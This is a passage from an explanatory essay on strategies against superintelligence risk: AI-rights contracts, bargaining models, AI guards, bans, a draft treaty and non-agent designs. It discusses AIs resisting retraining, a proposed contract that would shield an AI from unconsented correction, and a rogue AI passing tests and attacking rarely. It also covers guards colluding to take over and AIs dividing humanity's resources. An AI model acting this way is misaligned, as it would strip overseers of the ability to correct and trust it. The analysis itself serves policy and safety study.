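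Sekatskaya proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" under which deleting a digital agent would be a crime and the agent would own its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the computing power it needs to run. In return, it would pay taxes and answer for its actions in court. People would extend these rights gradually as each side earned the other's trust. An AI that no longer feared deletion would have less reason to attack, and she thinks it would also want to avoid a war that might damage the power grids and chip factories it relied on.

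The argument about fear is plausible for an AI that mainly wants to survive. But an AI that wants to use the world's resources for its experiments has a reason to take over even if nobody threatens it. The description of alignment as coercion also fits some kinds of training better than others. An AI that already has settled aims may have something to defend when developers retrain it. Earlier training helps produce those aims, and may have no prior values to suppress.

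Sekatskaya considers whether a superintelligence that could rewrite itself would delete its concern for people. She compares this to taking a pill that would stop you caring about babies, which you would refuse even for a reward because you care about them now. This is a good reason to expect an AI with decent values to keep them, but it doesn't explain how the AI would get them. Her contract would also protect the AI from any change it hadn't agreed to, so people would lose the power to correct an AI whose values had turned out slightly wrong.

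*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) offers a way to soften that conflict. Human rights often clash, and courts weigh them against each other under fair procedures. An AI could likewise have rights that a court could override if the AI became dangerous. This would make rights compatible with a legal power to shut the AI down, though somebody would still need the physical power to do it.

### Rights to trade

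Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want AIs to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, a narrower set of rights that companies already have. They mean AIs that are at least as capable as people and can pursue long-term plans. They argue that under present law, people and these AIs face a prisoner's dilemma. A company would want to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%, so the AI has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down.

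Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, although both would have preferred peace.

Trade can change this. If people could give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, and each side could count on many such exchanges, peace might be worth 8 to each instead of 3. Neither side would then want to attack a peaceful partner. But a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, since war is worth 1 to it and being attacked while peaceful is worth 0. Trade makes a stable peace possible in this example but doesn't guarantee it, and Salib and Goldstein say their proposal is not a panacea.

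They doubt that giving AIs a simple right not to be switched off would work. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and any gain for one side would be a loss for the other. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be no better, because the victim of a breach would not survive to sue. Ordinary contracts avoid these problems because each is small enough for a court to enforce and benefits both sides.

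The legal scholar Chesterman is more sceptical in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). He accepts that states could make AIs legal persons but thinks that none should do so at present. He worries that developers might use an AI's legal personhood to escape responsibility, leaving victims to sue a machine that owned nothing. Giving AIs property rights would partly answer this objection. His other worry is harder to answer. Licences, liability and penalties all assume that the state can compel obedience, but a superintelligence might evade or manipulate whoever tried to enforce them.

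### When the AI no longer needs people

People and AI systems can both gain from trade even when their abilities differ greatly. Suppose an AI can produce 1,000 designs or carry out 100 site inspections in a day, while a person can produce one design or carry out one inspection. The AI gives up ten designs for each inspection it does, but the person gives up only one, so both gain if the AI gives the person five designs in exchange for an inspection. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Salib and Goldstein think it could keep human work valuable for much longer than many people expect.

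The example assumes the person will be there whatever the AI does. If the energy and land that support one person could run another AI, the existing AI might gain more by taking them than by trading with the person. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks well-paid human work could survive, allows for such an exception.

Mohseni models what happens as AIs become less dependent on people. In the model, if AI makes resources five times as productive, people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Suppose that share also sustains the human work the AI relies on. An AI that cares nothing about people but can achieve only half as much without them gains by leaving them that fifth. If it can achieve more than 80% as much without them, it does better by keeping everything. Once it needs nothing from people, they can keep a fifth only if they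 could destroy more than a fifth of its output in a conflict.

These thresholds don't depend directly on how capable the AI is. Mohseni assumes without proof that more capable AIs will need people less and lose a smaller share of their output in a fight. People might keep finding new work that AIs need, and others have argued that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them. But bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed. When one side can easily take what the other has, a peaceful agreement may leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met.

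The model also shows how much an AI would have to care. Give people's welfare a weight of *a* in the AI's decisions and its own goal a weight of 1 − *a*. If the AI needs nobody and gets its way completely, people end up better off than before AI only if

a > k / (k + s/e),

where *k* is how much of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources, *s* is how productive those resources are for people, and e is about 2.718. With *s* = 5, the weight must exceed 84% when *k* is 10, and 99.8% when *k* is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units, but the required weight approaches 100% whenever extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to people. An AI whose goal was easy to satisfy wouldn't need to care nearly so much.

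So neither proposal protects people from a superintelligence that doesn't need them, unless it already cares about them or they can still seriously damage it. Salib and Goldstein largely accept this. In a passage Mohseni quotes, they set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Sekatskaya hopes that superintelligences will keep relying on human infrastructure, but concedes that robots might eventually replace it.

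### Superintelligent guards

One hypothesis is that only a superintelligent agent can stop another, because nothing weaker would recognise its plans in time. If this is true, people need superintelligent guards, and safety would depend on the guards not colluding, because together they could take over as easily as the AI they were guarding.

Carlsmith holds the weaker view that blocking a superintelligence's plans will probably require superhuman help, but that it could come from a combination of people, narrow systems and less capable AIs that people have reason to trust. Nobody has shown that such a combination would be good enough. If it were, people could avoid creating a group of AI guards with the power to replace them.

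Rewarding each AI guard separately may not be enough to stop them from taking over together. Suppose there are five superintelligences that always want more, and any three of them would have a 90% chance of taking over a world worth 100. Each group of three could expect to gain 90 between them, so people would have to promise every such group at least 90. That means an average of 30 for each AI, or 150 in total, which is more than the world is worth. If three AIs had only a 50% chance, people would have to promise about 83 in total, leaving 17 for themselves.

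The plotters have a similar problem. Once three AIs agree on how to divide the world, one of the other two can offer a member of the group a better split. They also have to trust each other to share the winnings. People could make plotting riskier by rewarding any AI that exposed a plot. If each of nine fellow plotters had an independent 10% chance of informing, a plot would stay secret 39% of the time.

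However, similar AIs may not decide independently, as the discussion of AI reviewers showed, so they might all inform or all stay silent. The promised reward for informing also has to be credible, but once people depend on the guards for their safety, the guards may be the only ones able to enforce the promise.

Staged tests may work better on AI guards than on the AIs they watch. Carlsmith notes that a rogue AI can behave well in nearly every test and attack only rarely. A colluding guard has less freedom, because reporting even one real attack could ruin the plot. If it can't tell staged attacks from real ones, it has to let both through, and its supervisors can catch it when it fails to report a staged one. Testing a superintelligent guard this way, though, would require a staged attack convincing enough to fool it.

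### Whether peace among AIs would include people

The case for a balance of power is that many AIs with different aims would have reasons to stop any one of them from taking over. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, records the optimists' claim that defensive AIs would be at least as smart as any attacker. Sekatskaya expects that AIs with legal rights would police one another, since a successful takeover would threaten them too. Barak's argument that people could survive a misaligned superintelligence relies on a similar balance, though he wants the defenders to be on people's side.

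*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that rivalry between AIs could protect people even if the AIs were misaligned, greedy and stronger than them. If people can move from one AI's territory to another's, an AI that takes too much will lose the people it takes from. People can also threaten to produce only enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing. Both forms of protection require the AIs to want what people produce, so they would do little against an AI that wanted only the land and energy.

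Peace among AIs also needn't include humans. Suppose ten AIs each control 9% of the world's resources and people control the remaining 10%. If the AIs fought each other, each might lose far more than it could win. But if they agree to divide people's share equally, each gains a percentage point without upsetting the balance between them. Russia, Prussia and Austria did something similar when they divided Poland in the eighteenth century.

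The weaker AIs might object that they could be next, which would give them a reason to defend everyone's property. Robin Hanson, an economist whom Mohseni cites, hopes that people could live on income from their property under a law that all parties accept. This is probably the best argument for including people in the peace, but the AIs might be able to protect one another without protecting people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that better ways for AIs to make binding commitments could harm people, who may be less able to use them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that the same ability can support extortion.

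People could try to prevent such an agreement by playing the AIs off against each other. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) calls these interactions difficult to formalise and conjectures that some conflict is unavoidable if even one AI gains by confronting people. This conjecture isn't strong evidence, but nobody has a well-tested theory that predicts safety either.

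A balance that starts out friendly to people may also decay. Mohseni argues that if AIs that keep more for themselves spread faster, the AI population will stay aligned only while something reliably penalises them. Suppose panels of three AIs, chosen at random from the population, decide by majority whether to impose a penalty. If 10% of the population is misaligned, misaligned AIs hold a majority on about 3% of panels. That share rises to 35% when 40% of the population is misaligned and 65% when 60% is, so the penalties become less reliable as misaligned AIs become more common. Choosing the panels more carefully could slow this decay, but people would need to know which AIs were aligned.

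## Not building superintelligent agents

People can still decide not to build a superintelligence, even though they can't rely on a bargain with one that doesn't need them. Carlsmith calls this avoiding the problem. It most directly challenges the claim that alignment is the only viable strategy, because it doesn't require anyone to know how to give an AI good aims. Some people want to ban superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe. Others want companies to slow down so that safety research can catch up. A third group would build systems that provide much of the benefit without being superintelligent agents.

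### A ban until safety is shown

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence would be developed "safely and controllably". The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

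Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposed prohibition was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. On this reading, developers would have to show that a superintelligence was safe before building it, much as drug companies must for a medicine before selling it. Nobody can yet show that a superintelligence would be safe, so the prohibition could last a long time.

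Politicians have since proposed permanent bans. In Britain, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill on 8 September 2026. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one on 23 September that would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes), the American bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process existed, and would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. The bill was still in committee after the November elections.

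A ban needs a definition that inspectors and courts can apply. According to a summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the American bill covers systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Lawyers could argue for years about whether a particular system does that. It is much easier to check how much computing power went into training it.

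### A draft treaty

A national ban would leave developers in other countries free to continue. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody could safely test for that, the treaty limits what goes into building AI:

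| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Giving an existing model further training with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using approved methods |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
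| Research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect | Forbidden |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Inspectors would concentrate on chips, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised ones and few companies can make them. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The largest unmonitored cluster would have 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that can each do about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, it would need two years to do 10^24 operations, so anyone hiding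 a cluster of that size would make slow progress.

Forbidden research is harder to detect, since it can start with an idea in someone's head. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would make monitoring easier. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says AI is likely to automate such research, in which case inspectors would learn less from interviewing scientists and would need to know more about what the computers were doing.

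### What happens as training gets cheaper

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes *C* operations to train today, an equally capable one will take

C / 3^t

operations after *t* years. The table applies this to a model that takes 10^24 operations today.

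| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1 day |

After a little over four years, anyone could train such a model without permission. The model in this example isn't a superintelligence, so the table shows how quickly fixed limits would weaken, but not when they would fail to prevent a disaster. The treaty restricts research to slow this weakening. If the restrictions reduced the annual improvement from a factor of three to a factor of 1.5, it would take more than 11 years to reach the same point.

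The draft would also let the head of the treaty's technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower its limits to compensate for better algorithms. But the limits can't keep falling indefinitely, because they would eventually have to cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

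A sudden discovery would be worse than steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Their treaty also assumes that governments act before anyone has trained an AI that can do much of AI research itself. If governments acted later, they would have to control how people used existing models as well as how people trained new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI had started to speed up the development of its successors, so the 2025 draft may already need to be stricter.

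### Slowing down to gain time

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

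His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted to keep advanced chips from China in the meantime, so that China wouldn't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

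The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, but the American government did not. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026). Two weeks later he said the companies would police each other (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). So each side suspected that a slowdown would benefit the other, but the two countries agreed that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

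*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of progress. One possible limit, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop a better one. This rule would have the most effect when progress was fastest. It would slow development by a quarter to a third if each generation otherwise took six months, and by two-thirds to three-quarters if AI had cut that time to one month.

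Anthropic has also put off pre-training its next model (the first and longest stage of training) until at least January 2027, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Such a short delay by one company won't change much unless others do the same. New laws have become more likely since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* found it still unclear what the party would do.

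Supporters of a ban don't think a slowdown is enough. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". This goes too far, since extra time reduces the risk if researchers use it to make progress on alignment. But if alignment can't be achieved, a slowdown only delays the loss of human control.

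### A scientist that doesn't act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that developers could build a very capable AI that isn't an agent. They describe dangerous agents as having intelligence, goals of their own and the means to act on the world. Their "Scientist AI" would have only the intelligence. It would try to explain what it observes and answer questions.

The system has two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the data and estimates how likely each is to be true. The other uses those theories to answer questions, giving each answer as a probability. When the system reads a person's claim, it treats the text as evidence that the person made the claim, not as a fact. If a company says in a press release that a drug is safe, one theory of why it says so might be that the drug is safe, and another that the company wants to sell it.

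Bengio and colleagues hope that such a system could also act as a safeguard for agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over its theories:

P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true).

Suppose the laboratory's agent proposes releasing a modified microbe. One theory, with a 90% chance of being true, implies a 0.1% chance of harm. Another, with a 10% chance of being true, implies a 50% chance. The weighted average is about 5.1%, so a safeguard that blocked any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would stop the release. A safeguard that relied only on the most likely theory would allow it.

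This idea is promising because the safeguard could work without the system having any goals. But the system would need to understand the agent's plans, so it might have to be superhuman at prediction to supervise a superintelligent agent. Nobody has built a Scientist AI anywhere near that capable, and Bengio and colleagues have yet to show that their training method would keep it from developing goals.

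### Many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a large collection of AI services, instead of one general agent, could provide very advanced abilities. Each service would do a limited job with limited time and resources. Some would design and test new services, so the collection could improve quickly without any single system improving itself.

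In the laboratory, one service might suggest compounds, another predict side effects, a third plan experiments and a fourth check the others' work. The staff would decide what to study and which results to act on. The service that predicts side effects would have no budget to protect and no stake in how the research turned out, so it would have much less reason to seek power than an AI director would. Drexler thought this was closer to how companies develop software, and that a superintelligent system didn't have to be a single agent with long-term plans.

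His proposal would be slower than handing everything to a director, because people would have to connect the services and make decisions. It also wouldn't remove every danger. A service that designs molecules could help someone make a poison, and services could interact in ways nobody expected. But these problems are closer to ones people already know how to manage.

### Whether tools stay tools

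The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools tend to become agents because agents are more useful. An AI that can place an order is worth more to a business than one that can only recommend it. An agent may also learn faster, since it can choose which experiments to run and what information to look for. A company that limited itself to tools would therefore be at a disadvantage.

Language models are strong evidence for this view. Developers first trained them to predict text, a passive task. Companies then added training on conversations, access to software and the ability to work alone for hours, and within a few years such systems were breaking into other companies' computers. Someone could similarly turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. The program for this might be only a few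 lines long.

A predictor could also influence the world without anyone turning it into an agent. If people act on its forecasts, a forecast that a bank will fail can make the bank fail. Training that rewards accurate forecasts might then teach the system to make predictions that come true because it made them. Stuart Armstrong has suggested scoring such a system only when nobody sees its answer, which would remove the reward for influencing events. This is a good answer to that problem, but it doesn't stop anyone from building an agent around the system.

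Drexler's defenders can reply that people have to decide to connect the services and give them an overall goal, so a law could forbid it, and safety doesn't depend on predicting what a superintelligence wants. The reply is sound, but it makes the proposal depend on enforcement. A company that builds only tools creates no agents of its own, but it does little to protect the world from anyone else's unless its tools are good enough to help stop them.

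### Whether competitors would defect

The most common objection to every version of this option is that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway. Scher and colleagues largely accept this objection when one country acts alone. They want a global agreement because they estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

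Whether states would keep such an agreement depends on what they think a superintelligence would do for its owner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) contrasts people who expect the first country to build one to dominate all the others with people who expect everyone to lose control of it. Both groups expect superintelligence to be enormously powerful, but they disagree about whether anyone could control it.

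Suppose two states each think that whoever builds a superintelligence will keep control of it with probability *q*. For each state, winning the race and keeping control is worth 100, being dominated by the winner is worth 20, a world without superintelligence is worth 50, and a loss of control by either state is worth 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The table shows the expected value for one state, based on these invented numbers.

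| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | 20q |
| Race | 100q | 60q |

Racing is better for any *q* above zero if the other state races, but only for *q* above 50% if the other state holds back. Two states that both thought superintelligence would probably escape control would therefore hold back if each could be sure that the other was doing the same, so inspections are enough to make a treaty between them stable. If they thought control was likely, each would want to cheat even if the other complied, and the treaty would need penalties.

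This is a problem for a ban meant to give alignment research time to succeed. As the research progresses, *q* rises, and so does the temptation to break the treaty. A false belief that alignment had been solved would also increase that temptation. The treaty would then need its strongest enforcement shortly before it was due to end.

Past treaties offer mixed evidence. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and experts generally credit it with limiting how many countries have nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it couldn't survive one unaligned superintelligence. States did ban blinding laser weapons before they came into general use, so governments can sometimes agree to give up a technology in advance.

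Hunt notes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a reason not to stop alone, and asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included everyone. The question is fair, because the worry about authoritarian states getting there first doesn't apply to a pause that stops them too.

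A government that tracks chips and interviews scientists to enforce the treaty could misuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this, but answer that on the present course a superintelligence might give between one and ten people unmatched power. That comparison favours the treaty only if the superintelligence would obey those people, or if inspectors' powers stayed limited over a halt that might last decades.

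### What a delay costs and what it buys

A delay also postpones any benefits. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose, very generously, that an aligned superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it existed. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If waiting could eventually eliminate a 10% risk, a delay of up to about 13 years would be worthwhile.

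Scher and colleagues use the same 10% figure to argue for a halt that could last decades, which this calculation wouldn't support. But if a superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the limit on the delay rises to more than a century, and it rises further if the calculation includes future generations. The people who expect the greatest benefits from superintelligence therefore have the strongest reason to keep any delay short. Narrow AI could also provide some of the medical benefits during the delay.

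The calculation assumes that people use the delay to reduce the risk. A ten-year pause with no progress on alignment would postpone the danger by ten years. That is worth something, but it isn't a solution unless people are willing to keep waiting. The pause could also make the danger worse if chips and ideas accumulated and companies rushed to use them when it ended. The MIRI treaty is meant to prevent this by restricting research and by ending when certain conditions are met, not on a set date. Those conditions might include a record of solving alignment problems over many years, expert agreement that the methods work, and a single internationally monitored project to build the first superintelligence.

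The case for a ban is strongest if nobody can solve alignment in the time available. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that AI is becoming more capable much faster than researchers are learning to control it. Scher and colleagues point out that developers haven't yet solved easier problems, such as stopping models from cheating or lying to users. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that they couldn't. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no reason to think Anthropic would reach that conclusion in time.

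Alignment needs a technical result that no one has found yet. One group of researchers could find and publish it, but it may not exist in any usable form. Not building superintelligence requires no discovery, but many governments and companies would have to keep to an agreement for as long as the danger lasts. More research money could help with alignment but would do little to secure an agreement, which depends on whether leaders believe the danger is real and trust each other's promises. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist today, and suggest that countries begin with measures to build trust and share information, then add limits as they become willing to accept them.
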